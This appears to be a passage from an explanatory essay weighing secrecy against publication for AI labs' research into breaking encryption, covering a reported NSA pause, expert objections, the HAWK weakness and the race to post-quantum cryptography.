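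Publication also carries risks. *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chen warned OpenAI's staff that a breakthrough could "melt the internet" and be worse than the recent emergencies in which many websites had to install urgent fixes. Replacing encryption takes much longer than installing a software fix. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their move to post-quantum cryptography to take several years and are now trying to finish in the first half of 2027.

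Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause and noted estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates concern AI in general, so they don't show that a Chinese laboratory is 90 days from the same attacks. But if the gap in cryptography is similar, the United States would lose most of its lead during a long pause.

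Soghoian also questioned whether the NSA was the right body to hold the findings. The agency both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, and he said that outsiders never know whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge. If it saw every significant weakness first, it could warn defenders quickly or keep the weakness for its own use. Requiring the agency to tell the affected companies by a fixed date would answer part of this objection.

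In the joint statement, the companies argued for continuing the research because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. In a July comment that Willison (2026) posted, Matthew Green, another cryptographer, had argued that the world is choosing its new encryption now, so this is the best time for powerful public attempts to break it. The HAWK attack is a good example, since Anthropic found the weakness before anyone depended on the scheme.

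The case for secrecy is strongest for the details of a working attack on encryption that people still use. Defenders can begin replacing that encryption after a general warning, without knowing how the attack works. The case for stopping the research is weaker, because someone has to look for a flaw before anyone can warn defenders about it. Even after a warning, secrecy prevents outside cryptographers from checking the companies' assurance that the post-quantum standards do not share the undisclosed weaknesses.
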